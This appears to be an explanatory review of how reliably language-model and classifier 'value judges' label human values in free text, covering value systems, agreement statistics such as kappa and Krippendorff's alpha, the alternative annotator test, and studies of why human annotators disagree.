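# How reliable are automated judges that classify values in free text?

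## What a value judge is asked to decide

A value judge is a language model or a trained classifier that labels which human values a piece of text expresses. Psychologists define values as broad goals, such as safety, independence or the welfare of others, that guide a person's choices across many situations. Social scientists use value judges to study what online communities care about. AI researchers increasingly use them to describe language models. They ask a model open-ended questions and have a judge label each answer. The labels are combined into a value profile of the model, so any systematic error in the labels also affects the profile.

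### Why researchers read open-ended answers

Psychologists usually measure people's values by questionnaire. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, for example, respondents read short descriptions of a person's goals and rate how much that person resembles them. Researchers still give language models such items. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) covers 106 models and 242 rating-scale items, with about 31.8 million queries. This method needs no judge because every answer is already a number.

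A model's questionnaire ratings predict its ordinary writing poorly. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares two value profiles for each of eight open models. One profile comes from questionnaire ratings. The other comes from the probability that the model would produce each of several ready-made answers to real queries, answers that earlier research with human raters had tied to particular values. Two versions of the questionnaire ranked a model's values similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation), but the correlation between questionnaire and answers was only about 0.3. For people, the questionnaire profile did help to predict which of the answers they identified with. Song and colleagues attribute the models' gap partly to questionnaire items that signal their subject so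 plainly that a model can recognise the value and give the socially desirable rating. When the researchers reworded the items to hide the subject, the ratings became less consistent.

The use of human questionnaires probably doesn't fully explain the gap between models' self-reports and their behaviour. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits peculiar to language models, such as refusing too readily. People then rated 2,500 open-ended samples of the models' behaviour, and the self-reports correlated with those ratings at only 0.09 on average. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.04 across nine measures of behaviour, including sycophancy. Both papers study behaviour in general, so their findings apply to values only by analogy.

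None of this shows that labelling free text works better. Song and colleagues considered labels for open answers too error-prone, so they used ready-made answers instead. But their method needs a model's internal probabilities, so they could run it only on open models. For a closed model, where researchers may see only the text, a value judge is the practical choice. Contreras's results suggest that a judge may miss the same things as the model whose text it labels. Language-model judges agreed with people moderately well overall (a mean correlation of 0.51), but on one trait, responsiveness, the models' self-reports matched the model judges (0.53) far better than they matched people (0.18).

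### From labels to a score

A judge labels one answer at a time, and researchers average the labels to say something about the model. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Compass Benchmarks*, which describes a platform for comparing models, define a model's score on a value as the judge's average output over many questions and over the answers the model gives to each. Suppose an answer counts +1 if it adheres to the value, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if it is unrelated. Then, for N answers:

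score = (number adhering − number opposing) / N

Suppose a model gives 200 answers, of which 90 adhere to security, 30 oppose it and 80 are unrelated to it. Its score is (90 − 30)/200, or 0.30. A model with 60 adhering answers, no opposing ones and 140 unrelated ones gets the same score.

Averaging presence and stance separately avoids the problem. For each of 11,616 Reddit forums, Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, averaged the probability that a value is present over all posts, and averaged the stance only over posts in which their classifier had found the value. Calculated this way, the first model above has a presence of 0.60 and a stance of 0.50, and the second has a presence of 0.30 and a stance of 1.

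### Two value systems

A judge needs a fixed list of values with definitions, which this field calls a value system. The most common one comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who set out in 1992 to find basic values that people in all societies recognise. The table lists his ten values in the order he arranges them around a circle, with definitions condensed from *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012).

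| Value | Goal |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | Personal success by society's standards |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break social norms |
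| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to one |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |

Universalism is the last value in the circle and sits next to self-direction. Conformity and tradition share one wedge, with tradition on the outside. Neighbouring values have compatible motives, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, defying authority serves self-direction and stimulation but goes against conformity. Schwartz (2022) describes two axes of conflict. One sets openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) against conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and the other sets self-enhancement (achievement, power) against self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism). Hedonism is shared between openness to change and self-enhancement.

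Schwartz compares the circle of values to the continuum of colours and has called his own division of it arbitrary. A judge therefore has to classify some texts that lie near the border between two values, and two competent readers may label these texts differently.

In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided the same circle into nineteen narrower values and tested them with a 57-item survey of 6,059 people in ten countries. They split self-direction into thought and action, for instance, and universalism into concern for people, for nature and for tolerance. They also added humility and "face", the protection of one's public image. A judge that returns only "security" misses the finer list's distinction between the security of society and personal security. In earlier research from Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for the security of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration does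 harm, while concern for personal security did not predict it at all.

The other common system is moral foundations theory. Graham, Haidt and colleagues present it in *Moral Foundations Theory* (2013) as an account of the intuitions on which different cultures build their moralities. They name five foundations, each paired with its violation: care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion and sanctity/degradation. The theory describes what people treat as moral without endorsing it. Atari, Haidt and colleagues later split fairness into equality and proportionality in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, but many value judges still use the original five. Unlike Schwartz's values, the foundations are not arranged in a circle. They also cover only moral concerns, so a text about pleasure or ambition may get several labels under Schwartz's system and none under this one.

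### The task as a function

Yao, Yi and Xie (2024), in *CLAVE*, give the task the form that much of this research follows, and their ValEval dataset holds over 13,000 examples of it. The judge receives the definition of a value v, a scenario or question x and a response y, and it returns one label:

J(v, x, y) → adheres, opposes or unrelated

To cover Schwartz's ten values, a researcher needs ten such labels for each text. *Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of about 20,000 model responses, illustrates this with two responses to the question of how much a hitman costs. One warns that hiring a hitman is illegal and offers help, and is labelled "adheres" for conformity, security and benevolence. The other quotes a price range, and is labelled "opposes" for conformity and security and, more surprisingly, "adheres" for achievement. The labels describe the response, with the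 question serving only as context.

Three labels don't cover a text that discusses a value without taking a side. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) therefore uses four, with a neutral stance separate from "not present". Other papers grade how strongly a text supports or opposes a value. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) uses five labels, starting from "strongly opposes", and *VALUEFLOW* (2026) uses a scale from −10 to +10. On both scales, the midpoint can mean either that the text is balanced or that the value never comes up.

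### Four questions about one answer

Researchers may ask a judge whether a value is present, what stance the text takes towards it, or which value is strongest. Readers of the results often want to know something else, namely whether the writer holds the value. An invented example shows how far the answers can differ. A student wants to leave a law degree and train as a cook, against their parents' wishes, and asks for advice. The reply is:

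> This has to be your decision, because you are the one who will live with it. Your parents' disapproval is no reason to stay. Before you withdraw, ask whether the university will hold your place for a year, and check that you can cover your rent. Then tell your parents yourself. They have supported you for a long time, and it would hurt them to hear it from somebody else.

One reasonable labelling under Schwartz's ten values is this:

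| Value | Present? | Stance | Advice that supports the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Yes | Adheres | The decision has to be the student's own |
| Conformity | Yes | Opposes | Disapproval is no reason to stay |
| Security | Yes | Adheres | Keep the place open, cover the rent |
| Benevolence | Yes | Adheres | Spare the parents a hurt |
| The other six | No | Unrelated | None |

**Presence.** Four values are present, including conformity, although the reply advises against it. A judge that detects only presence would count this text towards conformity in a model's profile. Borenstein and colleagues, for example, found that Reddit's forum for atheists is among those where tradition is most present, which doesn't show whether its members approve of tradition or only discuss it. Whether a judge labels a value as present also depends on how much evidence it requires. In *Lessons Without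 Borders?* (2026), two models labelled the morals that people had drawn from stories. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, found none of Schwartz's values in 35.9% of them, while Google's Gemini found none in 4.8%. A strict judge might well leave benevolence out of the student example, since the evidence for it is in the last two sentences.

**Stance.** Once a value is present, the judge has to decide whether the text supports or opposes it. Self-direction, security and benevolence are labeled "adheres" here, and conformity is labeled "opposes". The conformity label is open to dispute, because the definition of conformity also covers not upsetting others, and the closing advice leans toward that. Some judges assess presence and stance in separate steps. The one in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* uses a smaller model to find the values in a text and a larger one to score the stance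 on each.

A judge may be asked to name only **the strongest value** in a text. For the student example, most readers would choose self-direction. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) set this task in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, using 1,000 short Russian texts. Each model named the value that a text most clearly expresses, followed by two runners-up. A single choice is easy to score, but it leaves out the security and benevolence in the student example and does not record stance. The list of ten values also has no "none" option, so the task assumes that every text expresses a value.

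**Holding a value.** A judge cannot tell from the reply alone whether its writer holds self-direction as a value. A student adviser might write it because the university tells its advisers to leave decisions to students, and a language model might write it because an operator's instructions call for encouragement. On Schwartz's account, a person's values form an order of priority that reaches beyond any one situation, so evidence that someone holds a value has to come from many situations or from asking the person. *AI and My Values* (2026) measures participants' own values with the 57-item survey, separately from the values that a model extracted from their casual chats.

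The gap is harder to close with language models because their self-reports are weak evidence. Consistency across situations would be better evidence, but Song and colleagues did not find it. A model gave similar ratings to questionnaire items on the same value, but did not assign similar probabilities to answers tied to the same value. It is therefore safest to read a value profile built from a judge's labels as a record of how often a model expresses each value in reply to a particular set of questions.

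### Judges and annotators

A prompted judge is a general language model that works from instructions and value definitions, with no further training. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* uses typical instructions, which name and define one value and direct the model to judge the intent and actions in the response rather than rely on phrases such as "I value". But Chetvergov and colleagues gave their models the names of the values without definitions.

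A fine-tuned judge is a model trained further on texts that people have labelled for values. Borenstein and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model small enough to run over millions of posts. Another such judge is ValueLlama, part of the method for measuring values in text that Ye, Xie and colleagues propose in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*.

The people who label texts also differ in training. Trained annotators have studied the value system or were instructed in it before starting. The three who corrected labels for FULCRA held at least a master's degree in psychology, while the twelve who worked for Chetvergov and colleagues received a short introduction to Schwartz's theory and a guide with definitions and examples. Crowd workers do short paid tasks through an online platform, usually with brief instructions and no background in the theory.

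Researchers test a judge against reference labels, which they treat as correct and usually take from a majority vote of annotators. Models sometimes help produce the labels or choose the texts. For FULCRA, GPT-4 labelled each response five times, and people corrected only the responses on which its labels varied most. Chetvergov and colleagues included a text in their test set only if two models agreed on its strongest value, and people then labelled it. A judge's score on such a set partly reflects its agreement with other models.

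## How agreement between a judge and people is measured

To check a value judge, researchers have people label a sample of the texts it labeled and compare the two sets of labels. The measured agreement depends heavily on the statistic they choose. Most values are absent from most texts, so a judge can agree with people on nine texts out of ten by marking a value absent every time.

### One value, two labellers

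Suppose people and a judge label 1,000 answers for a single value. People find the value in 100 answers. The judge finds it in 60 of those and in 40 answers where people did not.

| | People: present | People: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: present | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Judge: absent | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of texts that the judge and people label the same way. Here it is (60 + 860)/1,000, or 92%. But a judge that never flags anything would reach 90%, since people find nothing in 900 of the 1,000 answers.

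Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement two labellers would reach if each flagged answers at random but at their usual rate. In the example, both flag 10% of the answers. By chance, they would both label 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of answers "present" and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% "absent", so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judge that never flags anything has a kappa of 0.

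Precision is the share of the judge's flags that people confirm (60 of 100). Recall is the share of the people's finds that the judge also finds (again 60 of 100). F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 0.60. F1 leaves out the 860 answers in which neither side finds the value, so a judge can't raise it by correctly marking the value as absent. The judge that never flags anything has an F1 of 0.

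Both kappa and F1 depend on prevalence, the share of texts in which the value is present according to the reference labels. Suppose people find the value in 500 of the answers, the judge also flags 500, and they still agree on 92%. Chance agreement is now only 50%, so the same 80 errors give a much higher kappa.

| Case | Raw agreement | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence 10% | 92% | 0.56 | 0.60 |
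| Prevalence 10%, judge never flags | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Prevalence 50% | 92% | 0.84 | 0.92 |

A judge's kappa may therefore be lower on hedonism than on security because hedonism is rarer, even if the judge makes no more errors on it.

The choice of texts has a similar effect. Borenstein and colleagues tested their Reddit classifier's stance labels on 20 texts per value, all chosen because the classifier had found that value in them with high confidence. They did not use random posts because few would have expressed any value. Two annotators labelled the stance of each text as positive, negative or neither, with a kappa of 0.47, and then settled their differences by discussion. On the texts with a positive or negative stance, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.72 against the settled labels. That figure applies to texts in which the classifier was already confident of the value, so it does not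 show how often the classifier misses a value.

### Several values, several people and graded ratings

Kappa suits tasks in which each text gets exactly one label, such as naming its strongest value. The formula stays the same, with chance agreement summed over all ten values.

When a text can express several values at once, researchers usually calculate F1 or kappa for each value and combine the results. Suppose a judge has an F1 of 0.90 on security, which people find in 500 texts, and 0.20 on hedonism, which they find in 10. The plain average, called macro F1, is 0.55. Micro F1, which pools the hits and errors for both values, is about 0.89 if the judge flags each value as often as people do. Macro F1 is the better guide for a value profile, because a profile gives each value its own score, whether the value is rare or common.

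Some researchers count how many values a judge and a person both list for a text. If the judge lists accessibility, accountability and equality and the person lists accessibility, equality and safety, the overlap is two. This count doesn't penalize extra values, so a judge that listed every value every time would get the highest possible score.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of labellers, with missing labels and with ordered scales:

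α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between labels for the same text. D_e is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the texts. For the judge in the first example, alpha is about 0.56, the same as kappa. For the judge that never flags anything, alpha is slightly below zero (−0.05), because it also falls when two labellers use a label at different rates.

For ratings of intensity, researchers often use a rank correlation such as Spearman's ρ. They rank the texts once by the judge's ratings and once by people's. If no ratings tie,

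ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a text's two ranks and n is the number of texts. A rank correlation shows whether the judge puts texts in the right order, but not whether its ratings are right. Suppose people rate five texts −2, 0, 1, 3 and 5 on a scale from −10 to +10, and the judge rates them 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, although the judge rates every text three points too high and takes the one text that opposes the value for mild support. Alpha, if larger gaps count for more, is only 0.50. A rank correlation is enough for finding the texts that express a value most strongly. An average score for a model also requires the ratings themselves to be right.

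Borenstein and colleagues used rank correlation to test whether their classifier could detect that a value is present. Three annotators ranked sets of three texts by how closely each related to a value. In each set, the classifier had given one text a high probability of containing the value, one a middling probability and one a low probability. The annotators' rankings correlated with one another at 0.63 on average, and the classifier's ranking correlated with the average of theirs at 0.51. The gap between classifier and people is probably wider than these figures suggest, because an average of three rankings is less noisy than one person's ranking and so easier to match.

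### The human benchmark

A kappa of 0.56 is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same texts. Even careful annotators sometimes disagree with the majority, so they would not get a perfect score either. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) note in *AltRA-Test* that the score people can reach differs from task to task. A judge that matches the majority on 70% of texts is doing well if a typical annotator does so on 72%, but badly if the annotator does so on 95%.

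Scoring annotators against a majority they helped to form is unfair to the judge. If three annotators label texts by tossing a coin, each matches the majority 75% of the time, because the other two outvote them only when both toss the opposite side. A judge that also tosses a coin matches the majority only 50% of the time, although it is as good as they are. Holding out one annotator at a time, and scoring both that person and the judge against the remaining annotators, removes this unfairness.

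Measured agreement also depends on how annotators' judgments are combined into reference labels. An earlier comparison found that language models detected moral values better than people did, but *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) criticises it for using a strict majority vote. That rule keeps the clearer cases and leaves out texts in which only one annotator noticed a moral value. Other researchers count a value as present if at least one annotator marks it. A judge that finds only the obvious cases will have high recall under the majority rule and lower recall under the more inclusive one.

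### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with a held-out annotator into a statistical test of whether a researcher can justify using a judge in place of a human annotator. The test needs at least three annotators, and 50 to 100 texts are usually enough.

1. The annotators and the judge label the same random sample of texts.
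2. The researcher leaves out one annotator. For each text, the researcher works out what share of the remaining annotators agree with the judge, and what share agree with the person left out.
3. The judge gets a point for every text on which its share is at least as high as the person's. The person gets points in the same way, so a tie gives a point to both. Dividing each total by the number of texts gives two "advantage probabilities".
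4. The researcher subtracts an allowance, ε, from the person's probability, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. If a paired t-test shows that the judge's probability is significantly higher than the reduced figure, the judge wins against that person.
5. The researcher repeats this for every annotator and corrects for the number of tests.
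6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose three annotators label a text "present", "present" and "absent", and the judge says "present". If the third annotator is left out, the judge agrees with both remaining annotators and the third agrees with neither, so only the judge gets a point. If the first is left out instead, the judge and the first annotator each agree with one of the remaining two, so both get a point.

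The size of the allowance can change the outcome. If, over 100 texts, the judge does better than the left-out annotator on 12, worse on 20 and equally well on 68, the advantage probabilities are 0.80 for the judge and 0.88 for the person. The judge then wins with the allowance for experts (p is about 0.02, before the correction for several tests) but not with the allowance for trained annotators (p is about 0.11). The result could therefore depend on whether a researcher counts psychology graduates with a short briefing as experts.

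Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. None of the datasets used a value system, but in one of them the results depended on what was being rated. Experts had rated the emotional support in replies to queer teenagers on ten aspects. Every model passed on sensitivity, but all of them failed on the same four other aspects. A single test for all ten of Schwartz's values could hide the same kind of difference, so testing each value separately is safer. Calderon and colleagues also recommend a separate test for each domain in which a researcher plans to use the judge.

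The test requires the same people to label all the texts, which is often impractical with crowd workers. Omar and colleagues, including all three developers of the original test, created a version without this requirement. They draw three human labels for each text, replace one with the judge's label, and compare Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if the researchers can be statistically confident that disagreement (1 − α) grows by less than 10%. For instance, if three people reach an alpha of 0.60, the alpha for two people and the judge has to stay above 0.56.

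The experiments tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6. The judge passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 with the best prompt for each combination. The dataset mattered more than the model or the prompt. Scruples, a dataset of moral verdicts on real-life anecdotes, is probably the closest to value labelling. Human panels reached an alpha of 0.38 on it. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised this to 0.45, while replacing one with the small model Llama 3.2 3B lowered it to 0.08.

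Passing either test is weaker evidence of reliability than it may seem. Calderon and colleagues warn that a judge that always gives the same answer can pass their test if one label is very common, which is a serious problem for rare values. If three experts all find a value in the same 10 of 100 texts, a judge that never flags the value still ties with each expert on the other 90, and with an allowance of 0.2 it beats all three. Calderon and colleagues propose weighting the texts so that rare and common labels count equally, and this judge then fails.

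Passing the test also means little if the human labels are poor. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a judge giving random labels could pass when human agreement was below an alpha of 0.1, and they recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. This threshold matters for values because people who label social media posts often disagree.

Neither test accounts for the direction of errors. A judge that occasionally misses tradition but never wrongly flags it may pass, but its misses add up over thousands of answers and make a model look less traditional than it is. The tests also can't detect errors that the judge shares with the annotators.

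### What "reliable" can mean

Researchers who call a judge reliable may mean that it gives the same labels when rerun, that it agrees with people, or that it measures the value it is meant to measure. Psychologists usually use "reliability" to mean consistency and call the third property "validity". Repeatability is the easiest to check because it needs no human labels, but it is also the weakest evidence, since a judge that labelled every text "security" would be perfectly repeatable.

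A small test published by the University of Helsinki comes close to this extreme. In *Poking the LLMs*, Pretnar Žagar describes using OpenAI models that are now old to label values in parliamentary speeches. The researchers used a list of values other than Schwartz's, with terms such as accountability, privacy and collaboration. They ran a model (the post names both GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5) ten times on 20 British speeches, with a setting that limits variation in its output. Only three values differed between runs, but just eight overlapped with the human annotator's.

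The model used only six different values, and four of them (collaboration, adaptability, education and accountability) made up 55 of its 58 labels. It seems to have relied on a few terms that fit almost any speech about policy. A repeatability check alone would not have revealed this. However, the test is limited because only one person labelled the British speeches, so we can't know whether a second person would have agreed with the first much better than the model did.

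Repeated runs with one prompt also don't show whether the labels would change if the prompt were reworded. Pretnar Žagar tried eight prompts and found that the choice of prompt strongly affected the overlap with human labels. The best prompt listed the values, gave detailed instructions and presented a single sentence rather than the whole speech.

Agreement with people is stronger evidence than repeatability, but a judge and human annotators can make the same mistake. If both associate churchgoing with conformity, they will agree on the label even when the churchgoers who wrote the texts don't care about conforming. To find such errors, researchers need evidence from outside the labelling task, such as questionnaires, which two groups have used in different ways.

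### Reddit labels and survey values

Borenstein and colleagues compared their Reddit labels with surveys of the places where the writers presumably live. In the forums of the 50 US states, the presence of tradition correlated at 0.55 with how conservative a state's residents are and at 0.63 with how religious they are. These correlations are encouraging, but they cover only one of the ten values, and neither survey measured tradition as Schwartz defines it. The comparison also left out stance.

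The comparison between countries was broader and much less favourable. The researchers collected Reddit posts from the forums of 32 countries, translated them into English where necessary, and compared the labels for all ten values with national results from Schwartz's questionnaires. The average rank correlation was −0.03, so a country's posts gave essentially no indication of its survey values.

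Even perfect labels might have failed this check, because Reddit users are not a representative sample of a country and translation may have removed some of the signal. Borenstein and colleagues also suggest that people react to events more online than they do in a survey. But the result rules out using such labels as a substitute for a survey of national values.

### Value Portrait

A more direct check compares people's ratings of texts with the same people's questionnaire scores. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) used this method to link responses to values without asking anyone which values the responses express. They took 104 questions from chats with language models, a Reddit forum and a newspaper advice column, and had GPT-4o write five different responses to each, 520 in total. About 46 people rated each response by how similar it was to their own thoughts. The raters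 also filled in the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. The researchers tied a response to a value if its ratings had a statistically significant correlation with people's scores on that value, stronger than 0.3 in either direction.

In one letter, a student asks whether to stay friends with someone who has started using drugs, and the response recommends bringing in a trusted adult. People who scored high on conformity tended to identify with the response (a correlation of 0.53), and people who scored high on self-direction tended not to (−0.36). The ratings had almost no correlation with benevolence (0.03), although a reader might well label the response that way.

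Han and colleagues developed this method after a similar check on 20 texts from each of two existing datasets, FULCRA and ValueNet, with 40 raters per text. GPT-4 had produced most of the labels in FULCRA. Crowd workers had labelled ValueNet, a collection of short descriptions of behaviour that Borenstein and colleagues used to train their Reddit classifier. The original label matched a value found through the questionnaire for only two of the FULCRA texts and one of the ValueNet texts. For example, "I bought her gifts from Amazon Prime" was labelled universalism, but people who scored high on universalism were less likely to say they would do it. Han and colleagues conclude that most of the labels probably reflect the annotators' biases and stereotypes.

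The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. With 40 raters, a true correlation of 0.3 would pass the threshold only about half the time, so the check must have missed some real links. Some of the links it found may also be false. Han and colleagues found 549 links among 5,200 correlations (520 responses by ten values), but roughly 220 would pass by chance even if no response were related to any value. They point out that when a response is linked to two values in the same direction, the two values tend to be close together on Schwartz's circle. But neighbouring values also correlate in the raters' own questionnaire scores, so chance links would show the same pattern.

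The two kinds of label also measure different things. An annotator decides whether a text expresses a value, while Value Portrait shows whether people who hold the value identify with the text. The two can differ even when the annotator is right. A response warning that it is illegal to hire a hitman clearly expresses security, but nearly everyone would agree with it, so the ratings would hardly vary with people's security scores. The low match is therefore weak evidence that the original labels misdescribe the texts, but better evidence against treating such labels as a measure of the values a writer holds.

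## Why trained annotators disagree about values

People who label the same text for values often disagree. In the Russian study by Chetvergov and colleagues, two annotators chose the same strongest value for only 62.4% of the texts (a kappa of 0.58), even though the researchers had kept only texts on which two models agreed. The right response depends on the cause. Careful checking removes mistakes, and better definitions reduce ambiguity. But if readers really see different values in the same text, neither will make them agree, and a majority vote only hides the difference.

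### Telling the causes apart

Annotators make mistakes when they skip a sentence, lose concentration or misunderstand a definition. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) distinguishes such errors from subjectivity, where a text has more than one valid label. Annotators may also disagree because of ambiguity. A text may lack necessary context, or a definition may not clearly cover a case, so even careful annotators have to guess. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) adds that some concepts are hard to apply.

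One round of labels rarely shows why annotators disagree. A researcher can find out by returning to the disputed texts and changing one thing at a time.

| Cause | What the researcher does | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Asks the same annotators to label the text again, then to reread it with the definition beside them | An annotator withdraws the original label |
| Ambiguity | Gives new annotators the missing context or a more precise definition | Their labels converge |
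| Different readings | Asks annotators who still disagree for their reasons, and has them label similar texts | Each keeps to the same reading and gives a reason that fits the text and the definition |

Suppose three annotators label the stance on conformity in the reply to the student who wants to leave a law degree. The first overlooks the sentence about the parents' disapproval and chooses "unrelated" by mistake, then changes the label to "opposes" on a second reading. The second chooses "adheres" because the reply ends by advising the student not to hurt the parents. The third chooses "opposes" because the reply tells the student to ignore the parents' disapproval. The second and third annotators might agree if they used Schwartz's nineteen-value list, which separates obeying rules from not upsetting people. If they still disagree, they probably differ over how much respect a child owes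 a parent's wishes, which no definition of conformity will settle.

*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) divides disagreement into a part that better study design can resolve and a part that reflects who the annotators are, and notes that many labels contain both.

The test can also give misleading results. If a researcher told annotators to choose "opposes" whenever a text advises against a parent's wishes, their labels would converge, but only because they had stopped using their own judgement. An annotator who has misunderstood a value will apply the same wrong idea to every text, which looks like a consistent reading. The test therefore includes annotators' reasons as well as their repeated labels.

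### Agreement in older corpora

Training alone did not produce high agreement in earlier datasets. Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues trained 13 students in repeated sessions to label 35,108 tweets on seven topics for *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (2020). At least three students labelled each tweet for the virtue and the vice in each of the five moral foundations. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, ranged from 0.16 for tweets about All Lives Matter to 0.38 for tweets about Black Lives Matter.

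Hoover and colleagues point out that moral content is rare in most of these tweets, which lowers kappa. They therefore also report an adjusted kappa, which ranged from 0.20 to 0.52 across the topics and was much higher for most individual foundations. For a yes-or-no label, it fixes chance agreement at 50%, however rare the label is:

adjusted κ = 2p_o − 1

The adjustment overcorrects when a value is very rare. In a set of tweets collected for hate speech research, kappa for care was 0.10 and adjusted kappa was 0.97, which corresponds to a raw agreement of 98.5%. But a majority of annotators marked care in only 11 of the 4,961 tweets. Annotators who never marked care would have had an adjusted kappa of 1. The high figures therefore mostly reflect agreement that a value is absent.

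The majority labels also did not always have majority support, because agreement from half of the annotators was enough. Most of the tweets about the 2016 US election had four annotators. Among the election tweets with an even number of annotators, 61% of the majority labels were ties, so a classifier trained on them often learned to treat a label as correct when half of the annotators had rejected it.

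Hoover and colleagues accepted some of this disagreement. They told annotators to be consistent but not to use shortcuts that would raise agreement by overriding their own judgement. They also recorded each annotator's politics. Ten of the 13 described themselves as liberal to some degree and two as conservative. If politics affects how people read moral language, the reference labels mainly reflect how liberal students read it.

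*Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) reports a wider gap between raw agreement and kappa. Three annotators judged whether particular values, rights and duties were relevant to a situation. Pairs of annotators agreed 90% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.07.

The best-known set of arguments labelled for values is *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023). It contains 9,324 arguments from sources such as political debates, newspaper editorials and religious texts. Three crowd workers labelled each argument for 54 narrow values, which the researchers grouped into 20 categories. "Be just" applies to 24% of the arguments and loyalty towards friends to 0.4%, so readers could learn little about any particular value from one agreement figure for the whole dataset. *Taking a SEAT* (2025) found that annotators of Dutch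 citizens' comments on energy policy agreed well on the topic of a comment but much less on its values.

### A study of 1,079 raters

None of these figures shows why the annotators disagreed. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected better evidence in *Whose Values?* by asking raters about their own values as well as the texts. They took posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans, removed those that GPT-4o judged hard to understand, and used the same model to find enough posts expressing the rarer values. Then 1,079 people from an online platform rated 30 posts each, which produced 32,370 sets of ratings for 5,211 posts, with a median of six raters per post.

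Raters first learned the meaning of the values from four invented posts, and could not continue until they chose the right answer for each. They then took a screening test with four posts that clearly did or did not express one of two values. Anyone who got fewer than two right had to leave. The others rated how strongly each post expressed each of Schwartz's nineteen values, from 0 to 6. To save time, they started with broad groups of values and rated the narrower values only in groups they had marked as present.

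For each post, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between two people's ratings of the nineteen values, and averaged the correlations over posts. They then repeated the comparison with a group or a model in place of one person.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a prompt only | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
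| GPT-4o after fine-tuning | 0.294 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, personalised | 0.334 |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result for the prompted model is weak evidence about current judges. The order of the other rows is more informative. Epstein and colleagues fine-tuned the model on average ratings for the 600 posts, out of a random 1,000, on which raters agreed most. The fine-tuned model agreed with individuals better than they agreed with each other, and about as well as the average of eight or more people did. It learned to predict averages, which are less noisy than one person's ratings, so this higher agreement doesn't make it a better reader than a person.

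Personalising predictions to each rater gives more direct evidence about why raters disagree. In an earlier round, 51 people rated the same 30 posts, and the researchers chose the 25 pairs of post and value that best captured how these people differed. One pair was "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" and novelty. For each pair, raters in the main study judged how far the post reflected the value. A statistical model then combined these answers with the fine-tuned model's ratings to predict how each rater would rate a new post. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings rose from 0.294 to 0.334.

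For eight of the nineteen values, raters who held a value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post: dominance, resources, achievement, self-directed thought, self-directed action, stimulation, personal security and societal security. At the usual 5% threshold, nineteen tests would produce about one such link by chance. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. There were also some political differences, with Republicans more likely to see hedonism, humility and concern for nature, for example.

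However, raters' own values cannot explain most of the disagreement. Raters differed most on caring, humility and dependability, none of which is among the eight. On these three, one person's rating was typically 1.5 to 1.6 points away from the average of the others. Raters differed least on personal security (0.4 points), probably because few posts expressed it and most people rated it zero.

Annotators may disagree about humility because of how it is defined. The nineteen-value list describes it as recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things, which could apply to many posts or to hardly any. People gave posts that GPT-4o had rated high on humility an average humility score of 1.43, compared with 1.35 for other posts, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the preservation of nature, the averages were 3.08 and 0.47. Testing a clearer definition of humility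 on new raters would show how much of the disagreement comes from the wording.

### Is there a single correct label?

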